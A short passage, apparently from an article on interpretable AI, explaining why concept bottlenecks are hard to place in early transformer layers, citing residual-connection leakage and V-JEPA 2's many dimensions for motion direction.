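Placing bottlenecks in earlier layers would be harder. In a transformer, the additive connections would carry information around the bottleneck without passing through its named concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts such bypasses as another route for leakage. If those connections were removed, everything that later layers need would have to pass through the named concepts. V-JEPA 2 uses dozens of dimensions to represent the direction of motion alone, so the list of concepts would have to be far more complete than any researchers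 have yet written for video.
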